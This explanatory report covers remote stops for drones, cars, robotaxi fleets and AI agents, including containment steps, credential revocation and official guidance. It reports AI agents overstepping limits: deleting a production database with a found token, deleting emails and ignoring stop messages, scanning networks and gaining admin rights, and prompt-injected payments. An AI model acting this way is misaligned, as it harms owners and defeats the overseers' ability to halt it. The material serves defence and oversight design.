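They can also fail without an attacker. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, its operators lost contact with it. The helicopter should have returned to base automatically, FlightGlobal (2010) reported, but it veered off to the northwest. (Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says that it should have circled. Either way, it did not do what it was supposed to.)

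The Fire Scout flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* placed the aircraft about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. They did so after about 20 minutes according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), and after roughly 30 according to ASIS International (2011), an association of security professionals.

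The Navy blamed a flaw in the software's logic, restricted the helicopters' operation and wrote a fix. The fleet had by then flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but that much ordinary flying had not prevented the failure. The fallback that worked was the second ground station, which didn't depend on the helicopter following its lost-link instructions.

As another check, the owner can store the boundary of the permitted area, called a geofence, in the drone, and the autopilot turns back or lands if the drone reaches it. This can stop a thief who uses a valid command to send the drone to a distant field, but not one who sends it to the wrong field inside the boundary. It also depends on the drone having an accurate position, and on nobody having edited the boundary or the software that enforces it.

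The last resort is flight termination, which stops the motors and sometimes releases a parachute. It is most useful when it has its own receiver and power supply, so that it works even if the autopilot doesn't respond to commands. It is also fast. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses all thrust at a height of 100 metres hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds, but at about 160 kilometres an hour. If it was flying at 15 metres a second, it lands almost 70 metres further on. That may be acceptable over a wheat field, but over a street it is probably better to let a thief keep the drone.

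Termination systems can also go off by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot reports that the Pentagon's testing office found that a wire from a Fire Scout operator's headset had pressed the space bar and started the helicopter's self-destruct sequence. The blog considers the headlines about a single keystroke sensationalist. In other cases, operators have had no gentler option. Engadget recalls that in September 2009 the US Air Force had to take down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan.

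### Slowing down a stolen car

General Motors has been able to slow down stolen cars remotely since 2008, through its OnStar service. The system works in stages, which Pursuit Response, a website about police pursuits, sets out:

1. The owner reports the theft to the police, then calls OnStar.
2. An OnStar adviser locates the car by satellite positioning and tells the police where it is. On some models, the adviser also blocks the ignition, so that the car won't start again once somebody has turned it off.
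3. When officers can see the car, the adviser makes its lights flash to confirm that it is the right one.
4. When the police say that conditions are suitable, the adviser reduces the engine's power. The car slows gradually, and its steering and brakes keep working.

GM requires a police report before it helps to recover a stolen vehicle, according to *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*. For Canadian customers, GM specifies that it blocks the ignition and slows the car at the direction of the police. These checks make it less likely that an OnStar adviser will stop the wrong car, or stop the right one in a dangerous place such as a level crossing.

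Remote slowdowns take time. In one case on Pursuit Response, the slowdown of a stolen Buick ended eight minutes after officers received the first message about its location. In another, from a 2009 GM press release on Auto123, police recovered a stolen Tahoe less than 16 minutes after somebody first contacted OnStar. By then, GM had used the slowdown 38 times in about a year. The company chose to publicise these successes, so typical times may well be longer.

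The process also starts only when somebody notices that the car is gone. If a thief takes a car from its owner's drive at 02:00 and the owner looks out at 07:00, a quick slowdown helps very little. GM offers a notification when the car's alarm sounds, but a thief may not set off the alarm if the car accepts their command as genuine. The slowdown also needs a working battery, a mobile signal and satellite reception.

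In these cases a human thief is still at the wheel and steers the slowing car to the side of the road, but a driverless car has to pull over by itself.

### Stopping a driverless taxi

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, its software is supposed to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The preferred way to reach this safe state is to pull over out of traffic.

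*Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, requires a manufacturer that wants to run cars without drivers to continuously monitor each car and its communication link, using a redundant network. The manufacturer must describe what the car does if the link fails, and how it comes to a controlled stop after a failure of the driving system, if practicable at a safe distance from the traffic lanes. The cars must also meet industry standards for detecting and responding to "false vehicle control commands". This is close to a legal duty to detect hijacking, but the rules set no time limit for detection.

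According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), remote staff must be able to immobilise a car. Manufacturers must also show police and firefighters how to disconnect the car's electrical power and, if it has an override system, how to immobilise it on the spot. If an intruder has altered the car's software, disconnecting the power is more dependable than the other two methods, but someone has to reach the car first.

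Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless vehicles in California have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars, for example around a fire. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

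Those two minutes cover only sending the direction. In its statement of reasons for the rules, the California DMV describes the manufacturer's duty as issuing a direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area. If a car then needs five minutes to drive out through traffic, it takes seven minutes in total to leave. If a fault or hijacking keeps the car from following the company's directions, it doesn't leave at all.

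Companies must now also report every immobilisation, meaning a stop in a live traffic lane from which a person has to retrieve the car or drive it away. For each one, they state how many minutes the stop lasted, whether the car was on rail tracks, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation of its decision from remote staff before it proceeds.

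Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the street for an answer. Each request was a sensible precaution for one car. Waymo had introduced the requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

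The Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls. The mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but this looks like the same count of stops, and one car could have stopped several times.

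People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and hindered firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker looks after.

The cars stopped one at a time, each for its own reason, and together they created a hazard that no single car's safety check had taken into account. Nobody had hijacked them, and for most of the day nobody had ordered the fleet to stop. Some of the cars blocked each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith also argues that a car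 that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition.

Three months later, on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped more suddenly around Wuhan, China, some on an expressway. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the stops began at 8:57 p.m. and that a suspected system failure had triggered the cars' safety stops. There were minor collisions but no injuries. Police also gave a "system failure" as the cause, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

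*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. A 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, and calls to customer service went unanswered. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central system than that their driving software had failed.

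If Zhu is right, Wuhan is an example of a heartbeat rule stopping many cars at once. Stopping whenever the supervisor is lost is safe enough for a cart in a warehouse, but a hundred cars that share one supervisor can all stop within seconds of each other when it fails, wherever they are. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China then suspended new licences for Level 4 robo-taxis.

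A stopped fleet can also run out of energy. In *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, Popa (2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. A car with an empty battery can't move, even if its rightful owner orders it to.

Waymo's eventual response to the power cut was better than just halting the cars. It stopped taking passengers in the area, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. An owner who suspected that an intruder had reached the whole fleet would have a harder choice, because returning the cars in waves keeps some of them driving longer on software that may be untrustworthy.

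Blocking network traffic may shut out an intruder without stopping the vehicles. When Sprint blocked the traffic that researchers had used to reach the Jeeps in 2015, the owners could keep driving. But a robotaxi that relies on remote staff would lose their help along with the attacker's commands, and might wait at a dark junction for a reply that couldn't reach it.

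## Stopping and containing an AI agent

Cutting the power to a warehouse cart stops the whole cart. An AI agent is harder to stop completely, because some of what it has started may be running elsewhere. Suppose the invoice agent follows a planted instruction at 02:00, and an engineer ends its process (the running copy of the program) at 02:35. Several things could still cause harm:

- The agent may have started two sub-agents to match invoices with orders, and passed the planted instruction on to them.
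- It may have scheduled another round of payments for 06:00.
- It may have saved a note in its stored memory that a supplier has new bank details. The next copy of the agent would read the note and pay the criminal.
- It may have sent its access token for the bank to the attacker, who can use it from any computer.
- The bank may already have 20 of its payments in a queue.

Sub-agents are especially easy to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other security agencies co-wrote, warns that agents may start secondary tasks and sub-agents in ways that operators can't always see.

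An agent may also use credentials that nobody gave it. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent at PocketOS, a car-rental platform, deleted the company's production database and backups without being told to in April 2026. The agent had run into mismatched credentials while working in a test environment, and it carried out the deletion with an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Revoking the agent's own credentials would not have disabled that token.

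### The steps of containment

No single action deals with everything on the list, so the engineer has to take several. The table starts with the steps that take effect fastest and are easiest to undo.

| Step | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | Tool calls the agent has not yet made | Calls that bypass the gateway; requests that other systems have accepted |
| Revoke credentials | Anyone using them, including a thief on another computer | Tokens that work until they expire; credentials the agent found elsewhere |
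| Cut network access | Traffic from the agent's machines, whatever credentials it uses | Stolen credentials and copies of the agent on other machines |
| Halt processes and sub-agents | Programs on machines the owner controls | Scheduled tasks, stored memory and sub-agents that nobody listed |
| Preserve evidence | Loss of the records that the other steps depend on | Harm still in progress |
| Reverse completed actions | Lasting effects of some payments, edits and deletions | Leaked data and emails that somebody has read |
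| Tell affected parties | Harm that only they can prevent | Victims whom the records don't identify |

If all the agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, one setting there can hold every new call. The agent can resume a minute later if the alarm was false. The pause has to work outside the model, because the model may not obey a message telling it to stop.

Revoking Drift's tokens stopped the thieves who were using them. A pause at the gateway would not have helped, because their requests never went through Drift. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own keys, which also lets the owner cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

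Cutting network access also stops an agent from using credentials that the owner doesn't know about, such as the token at PocketOS. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that agents that need network access go through a monitored gateway and reach only a strict list of approved addresses. It also advises organisations to map the channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights or run the model unmonitored. A copy on somebody else's computer would keep running after the cut. A complete cut can also disconnect the owner's monitoring tools.

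The engineer has to know that the sub-agents exist before stopping them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Agents should delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it. These records let the engineer trace the two sub-agents, and the expiry time eventually stops any that the engineer misses. The engineer should usually stop the main agent first, because it may otherwise start replacements for the sub-agents. The engineer also has to cancel the 06:00 payments and prevent the next copy of the agent from using the stored memory.

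Reversing what the agent did is often slower than stopping it. The bank can probably cancel payments in its queue, but may not be able to recover money that has left. Restoring a database to its state at 02:00 also erases genuine orders that arrived later. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends ways to roll an agent back to a version known to behave well, but this doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. Human approval can prevent a bad action but can't undo one. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) discusses this gap in its coverage of a study by theCUBE Research.

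Telling affected parties comes last in the table, but some of them need to know early. Only the bank can cancel the queued payments, so the engineer should call it at once, before knowing what caused the payments. Three of the ten practices in the October guidance concern reporting, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The Medicare case supports this concern, since Services Australia could not fix a flaw that nobody had told it about.

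An owner who rents a hosted agent may control only some of these steps. For example, the owner can usually revoke the agent's access to their own mail, but only the host can halt its processes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has a section on how providers and customers divide responsibilities.

### When evidence should come before shutdown

Killing a process erases its working memory, including text the model had just read, unfinished requests and any keys the agent had picked up. This memory may hold the only record of which invoice contained the planted instruction. If the agent runs on a single-use machine, which NIST recommends to make it harder for agents to coordinate secretly, its files may disappear too.

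In the October guidance, the agencies ask organisations to apply all ten practices continuously throughout an incident, so they probably don't mean that a harmful agent should keep running while investigators collect evidence. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the guidance as an instruction to collect evidence and then shut the activity down, which is the order in which the agencies number the practices.

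If the owner can pause the agent, there is much less conflict between stopping it quickly and preserving its memory. An engineer can pause the agent, copy its memory and then kill the process. If copying takes three minutes and the agent takes ten actions a minute, pausing it first prevents 30 actions.

That order works only if the pause holds. An agent with administrator rights over the gateway might be able to lift the pause, so shutdown should come first in that case, even if it destroys evidence. OpenAI's agents had obtained such rights on the server that supplied their software. Shutdown should also come first if the agent's next action could be as damaging as the deletion at PocketOS. Killing the process loses little evidence if a separate system has already recorded the full trace.

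The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without permission to write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, to keep agents from altering the record of their actions. In an example from its guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

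An operator might also watch a hijacked agent a little longer to find out how far the attack has spread. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't establish the scope of an incident may suspend far more than they need to. For example, if an engineer doesn't know which of a company's 50 agents read a malicious invoice, the safe choice is to stop all 50. But a hijacked agent can do more damage while it is being watched, as OpenAI found in July when its agents went on reading secrets for hours after the alert. Searching saved traces for the invoice gives the same information without leaving any agent running.

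### Credentials as a kill switch

A kill switch is any mechanism that stops an agent from outside its normal control software. For an AI agent, the most practical one is often revoking its credentials. Once they are revoked, neither the agent nor a thief with a copy can read the company's mail or pay from its account, even if the owner hasn't found all the processes still running.

A revoked credential may keep working for a while. In a common arrangement, the agent logs in through an identity provider, a service that verifies the agent's identity and issues an access token that lasts, say, an hour. The agent sends this token to the mail service with each request. The mail service checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity provider, which is fast and works even if the identity provider is briefly unavailable. But if the owner disables the agent's account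 20 minutes after the token was issued, the agent can't get a new token but can keep using the current one for another 40 minutes.

The developer site API Evangelist notes that OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most such logins, have no mechanism for notifying the mail service that something has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar problem inside the owner's own systems, where a customer-support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses, and the agent keeps using its saved permissions to perform sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

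Owners can shorten the delay between revoking an agent's access and the agent losing it by issuing tokens that last five minutes instead of an hour. The agent then has to renew its token 12 times as often, and it stops working sooner if the identity provider fails. Alternatively, a central system can check every request before it goes ahead, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Revocation then takes effect on the next request, but each request takes slightly longer and every agent depends on that system.

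The remaining option is to send a warning to the services that accept the token. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, completed two specifications for this around the start of September 2025. As Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, explains, the Shared Signals Framework defines how one service delivers security messages to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those messages mean. For Maria's email assistant, the exchange would run roughly like this:

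1. The identity provider and the mail service agree in advance which accounts and events they will exchange messages about.
2. An engineer revokes the assistant's session at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider sends the mail service a message that identifies the session and reports that it has been revoked.
4. The mail service verifies the message and refuses the assistant's next request, although its token has 40 minutes left.

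*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) states that receivers can use the messages to reduce the access of "human or robotic users", so software agents fit within the design. The receiving service still decides what to do with a message. The sending and receiving services must both support the standard, and products may support different parts of it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with security rules, but doesn't require a product to handle all three.

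OpenID Connect back-channel logout, an older standard that lets an identity provider tell an application to end a session, has been final since 2022, but WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has* describes it as almost unused. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in the subject. Even so, an owner should ask whether each service the agent uses acts on revocation messages, since many may wait for the token to expire.

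### How many actions a delay allows

The harm from slow revocation depends on how fast the agent works:

further actions = actions per minute × minutes until the credential stops working

Suppose a hijacked agent takes ten actions a minute, and its owner revokes its access just after it has received a new one-hour token. If the services it uses check only the token's expiry time, the agent can take 600 more actions. If the revocation comes at a random point in the hour, the agent can take 300 more actions on average.

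Microsoft has its own version of continuous access evaluation, which CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)* distinguishes from the open standard. Microsoft says in its documentation that it aims to respond almost immediately to events such as a disabled account, but that the delay can reach 15 minutes while the message spreads through its systems. In that time, the agent can take 150 more actions. The other rows in this table are illustrative.

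| How access ends | Longest delay | Further actions at ten a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token expires | 60 minutes | 600 |
| Revocation message, at Microsoft's stated upper limit | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Central check before every action | Until the next action | 0 |

The five-minute token stops the agent sooner than the revocation message here because 15 minutes is the slow end of Microsoft's range. If the message arrives in ten seconds, the agent takes only one or two more actions. But Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, since it relies on messages instead of expiry to end access. If a message never reached a service, an agent with a new token could take 16,800 more actions there. Combining messages with short-lived tokens would limit that risk.

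Revocation also can't undo what the agent did before the alarm. If detecting the hijacking took 25 minutes, the agent had already taken 250 actions, which brings the total to 850 with the one-hour token and 400 with the 15-minute delay. These totals count every action equally, but at PocketOS a single deletion did most of the damage. Only a check before the action runs is fast enough to prevent damage like that.

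### What the official guidance asks for

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** design and implement technical controls; make the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitoring systems.
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence; reduce and shut down undesired activity.
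- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly.

Stopping an agent quickly depends largely on preparation. NIST and the other agencies ask organisations to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" when they detect an incident or a near miss. They also want a written control policy that sets the response to defined situations, with systems that enforce it automatically. Organisations should design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them, and should give outsiders a way to report incidents.

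The practices are voluntary and mainly for training and evaluation. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy highly capable agents, so a firm that runs an invoice agent is not the main audience. The same mechanisms could still stop an agent redirected by prompt injection, although the guidance doesn't count that as a control incident.

The guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, fits that firm better. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for organisations that design, build, deploy or operate agents. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out quite a few that companies already run. Where organisations do use them, the agencies recommend:

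- credentials that expire when the job is finished, and separate temporary ones for high-impact actions;
- rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly;
- a way for people to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task;
- agents that stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain;
- limits on resource use that interrupt long-running tasks.

The May guidance also recommends that an agent keep some of its functions when others fail. Following this approach, an owner could respond to a weak alarm by blocking the invoice agent from paying invoices while letting it continue to read and match them. The agencies set no time limit for stopping an agent, so a company could follow the guidance whether it takes ten seconds or two hours.

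*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses changes that NIST is considering to its general handbook on incident response. In December 2026, CISA issued guidance on attacks that use AI, which are a different problem from hijacked agents. CISA also calls for faster containment, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

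### Authorising a stop in advance

At 02:25 the engineer has an alarm and the technical means to stop the invoice agent, but may not have permission. If the engineer has to wake a finance director who needs 20 minutes to decide, an agent that performs ten actions a minute will perform 200 more in that time. The owner can avoid this delay by deciding beforehand which alarms justify which steps, and authorizing software or the person on duty to carry them out.

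In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The episode lasted eight days. A policy of pausing any agent that scanned the network, regardless of how staff judged the alert, would probably have ended it much sooner.

The main cost is that automatic rules also stop agents that are working properly. An automatic pause is worth having if

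precision × harm prevented by a correct pause > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrong pause

When 2% of sessions are hijacked, the logistic regression has a precision of 0.076, or about 12 wrong pauses for each correct one. A correct pause therefore has to prevent more than about 12 times the cost of a wrong one. Suppose a wrong pause delays some invoices until morning and costs the company £50 in late fees. The rule saves money if a correct pause prevents more than about £600 of fraud, which one false invoice could easily exceed. If the agent instead runs a warehouse's night deliveries and a wrong pause costs £5,000, a correct pause has to prevent more than about £60,000 of harm. If the detector's precision were 0.55, that threshold would fall to about £4,100.

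The trade-off differs for each containment step as well as for each agent. Pausing new payments for ten minutes causes little disruption, while revoking every credential may take a morning to undo. Anthony (2026) reports in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that ServiceNow favours a graduated response, based on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business processes it supports. ServiceNow sells software for managing those processes, but its argument is reasonable, because an engineer who doesn't know that the invoice agent also releases the monthly wages could halt wages along with invoices.

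The October guidance calls for automated enforcement, but according to CyberScoop it also calls for senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. These requests are compatible if executives approve the rules in advance and make the slower decisions themselves, such as whether to suspend a whole project. Requiring an executive to approve every pause would be hard to reconcile with automated enforcement, because few executives would be awake and fully briefed in the middle of the night.

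### Article 14 and the stop functions on sale

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to intervene, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

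The recruiter's system that scores CVs would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't. Article 14 also sets no time limit for stopping, and doesn't specify whether the stop has to reach sub-agents, revoke credentials or cancel requests that other systems have accepted. A button that ends one process might satisfy the wording, though regulators could read "safe state" more strictly. The Article is also written for systems with somebody there to press the button, since it requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.

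The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. Owners therefore can't assume that an agent on sale now was built to meet Article 14.

There is little public evidence on what stop controls agent products offer. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers public information about 30 widely used agents. It lists four that carry out tasks autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented choices were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The index relies mostly on documents, so an agent without a documented stop control may still have one. It also doesn't show whether the documented controls work.

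One public case suggests that a stop command can fail when an owner needs it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, began deleting emails from Yue's inbox, although Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. It kept deleting after Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, and Yue had to rush to the computer hosting the agent to stop it. This is a single anecdote about an uninstructed action. Yue's messages went to the same model that was misbehaving, whereas pausing the agent from outside the model or revoking its mail token would not have depended on the model's response.

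## Keeping the stop working and out of the wrong hands

A command that stops a hijacked machine also stops one its owner still controls, so anyone who can send it can take the machine away from its owner without steering it. A bus operator whose buses won't start has lost control of them, whether the command came from a thief, an employee with a grudge or the factory. An owner who adds a remote stop as a defence therefore also has to protect it from misuse.

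### Machines that stopped, and machines that could have

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership. Some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. A contact in Melitopol told CNN's Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. The report relies on that one unnamed contact and doesn't identify who locked them. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealership. If the account is right, the stop worked for the rightful owner, but it would presumably also have worked on a paying customer's harvester.

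In a second, less clear case, some inverters in the United States, which convert the current from solar panels into the form that homes and power grids use, stopped working in late 2024 and showed a message telling people to contact their dealer. The hardware and software came from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer. In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye says that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and that the message appears automatically when the check fails. Deye said its contracts forbid distributors to sell uncertified models in the US. It also said that only "a few inverters" had shown the message and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. Sol-Ark, whose name appeared on the screens, said it had no control over what Deye did.

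Unnamed sources later told Reuters that someone in China had disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere that November, according to Utility Dive. The two accounts disagree about where the inverters were and whether a person was involved, and they may not describe the same event. For a household, though, the result is much the same whether a person disabled the inverter or the manufacturer's software withdrew its permission to run.

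Reuters also reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a device could let a sender bypass the owner's firewall, though finding one doesn't show that anyone has used it. According to TechCentral's version of the story, Reuters couldn't establish how many machines the experts had examined, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries.

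The evidence from Oslo also concerns only access. In 2025 Ruter, the city's public transport operator, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals: a new Yutong from China and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, the manufacturer could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL could not receive over-the-air software updates. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection.

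Yutong disputes this. It told Sustainable Bus, in *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that remote updates require the operator's explicit approval and don't affect vehicle control. Ruter reported no actual shutdown, and EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* says Ruter saw the problem as one for connected buses from any country. The consultancy EY did a review for Movia, Denmark's largest transport company, and found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses. EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, so its review is weak evidence against what Ruter found on the vehicle itself. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia still plans to tighten its security.

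Taking over a single staff account can give an attacker control of many machines. In November 2024, the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw that let them take over a Subaru employee's account. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, the account could remotely start, stop, lock, unlock and locate practically any internet-connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a friend's permission, they added themselves as users of the friend's parked car and unlocked it, and the friend received no notification. They did not claim to have stopped a moving car. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

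Some stories of misuse are unsupported by evidence. In July 2026 a viral video claimed that Ford had disabled a customer's Bronco over a late payment. KLIF's *Viral Ford Bronco Shutdown Claim Raises Questions About Remote Vehicle Controls* (2026) found no evidence for the claim, and Ford denied it.

### Who should hold the switch

The argument for giving the owner control of the stop is that the owner answers for the agent and knows what a stop will interrupt, such as paying the monthly wages. But the owner may be asleep, or a thief may have stolen their credentials. Owners can also be slow. Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents almost a week before OpenAI's decisive alert. The owner may not have full control of the switch, either. Ford charges drivers a monthly fee for a kill switch, according to Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall* (2026).

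Manufacturers can act on every machine they have sold, including those whose owners ignore recall letters. They also know the software best. EY's review says remote updates and diagnostics help operators maintain their buses but also make operators more dependent on manufacturers' systems. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told the House of Lords that all modern vehicles use software for safer driving and better diagnostics. But one weakness at the manufacturer can expose every customer, as it did at Subaru. Manufacturers also have their own commercial interests. Deye says its check enforced rules about where distributors could sell its products, but the error message went to households.

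An AI agent's host can halt processes that the owner can't reach, and may notice the same attack in several customers' accounts before any of them does. But a host can also misjudge a customer's unusual but legitimate work, and an intruder who captures the host's controls can stop every customer's agents. Owners can keep some independence from the host by holding the agent's mail or banking credentials themselves.

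The state's case rests on harm to people who neither own the machine nor chose it. An industry group links over 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity to Chinese-made inverters, and experts told Reuters that control of just 3 to 4 gigawatts could widely disrupt Europe's electricity supplies. A single household can't judge this risk. In July 2026 the US government decided that foreign companies might be able to turn off inverters remotely, and that hostile actors might commandeer robots. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) bars new foreign-made models of both from the authorisation they need, unless a government department approves them. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that in August the FCC partly narrowed the definition of the inverters covered.

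That measure is meant to keep switches away from foreign manufacturers and, through them, foreign governments, not to give the American state a switch of its own. Experts told Reuters that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, which might give the Chinese state the use of a manufacturer's switch. The same worry applies to any government that can compel a company to send a command. Movia estimated that choosing European buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

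These cases don't support giving one party sole power to stop an agent. The owner has the best claim to decide when work should stop, but outsiders need some power to protect themselves when the owner doesn't notice a problem. Hugging Face had that power over its own network without any control over OpenAI's agents. A power limited in this way seems easier to justify than a general power to switch off other people's machines.

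### A device secured against its owner

People argued about much the same problem two decades ago, when computer makers began adding chips that could attest to what software a machine was running, which the industry called trusted computing. Because even the owner can't read the chip's key, whoever writes the rules can enforce them against the owner. A record company, for example, could refuse to send a song to any computer that wasn't running an approved player.

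Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would acquire enormous power. He compared this single point of control to making everyone use the same bank. Supporters replied that the technology would make computers more reliable and better protected against malicious software.

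Some critics proposed an owner override, which would let a physically present owner make the chip report whatever software the owner chose. An outside company could then no longer use the report to enforce its rules. The industry group behind the chips refused, and its supporters argued that nobody could trust another person's computer if its owner could forge the report.

An owner who rents out an unattended drone wants a report that the renter can't forge. But if the manufacturer alone decides which software counts as approved, it can use the security check to block repairs or competing software. Physical presence is also poor proof of ownership, since a thief can walk up to a machine left alone in a field overnight, and the thieves in Chechnya had the harvesters with them.

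### Safeguards and the time they take

Most safeguards against a wrongful stop also delay a legitimate one. Suppose a company runs 400 delivery robots at night, and an engineer who suspects a hijacking can stop them all in ten seconds. Anyone who steals the engineer's password can stop them just as quickly.

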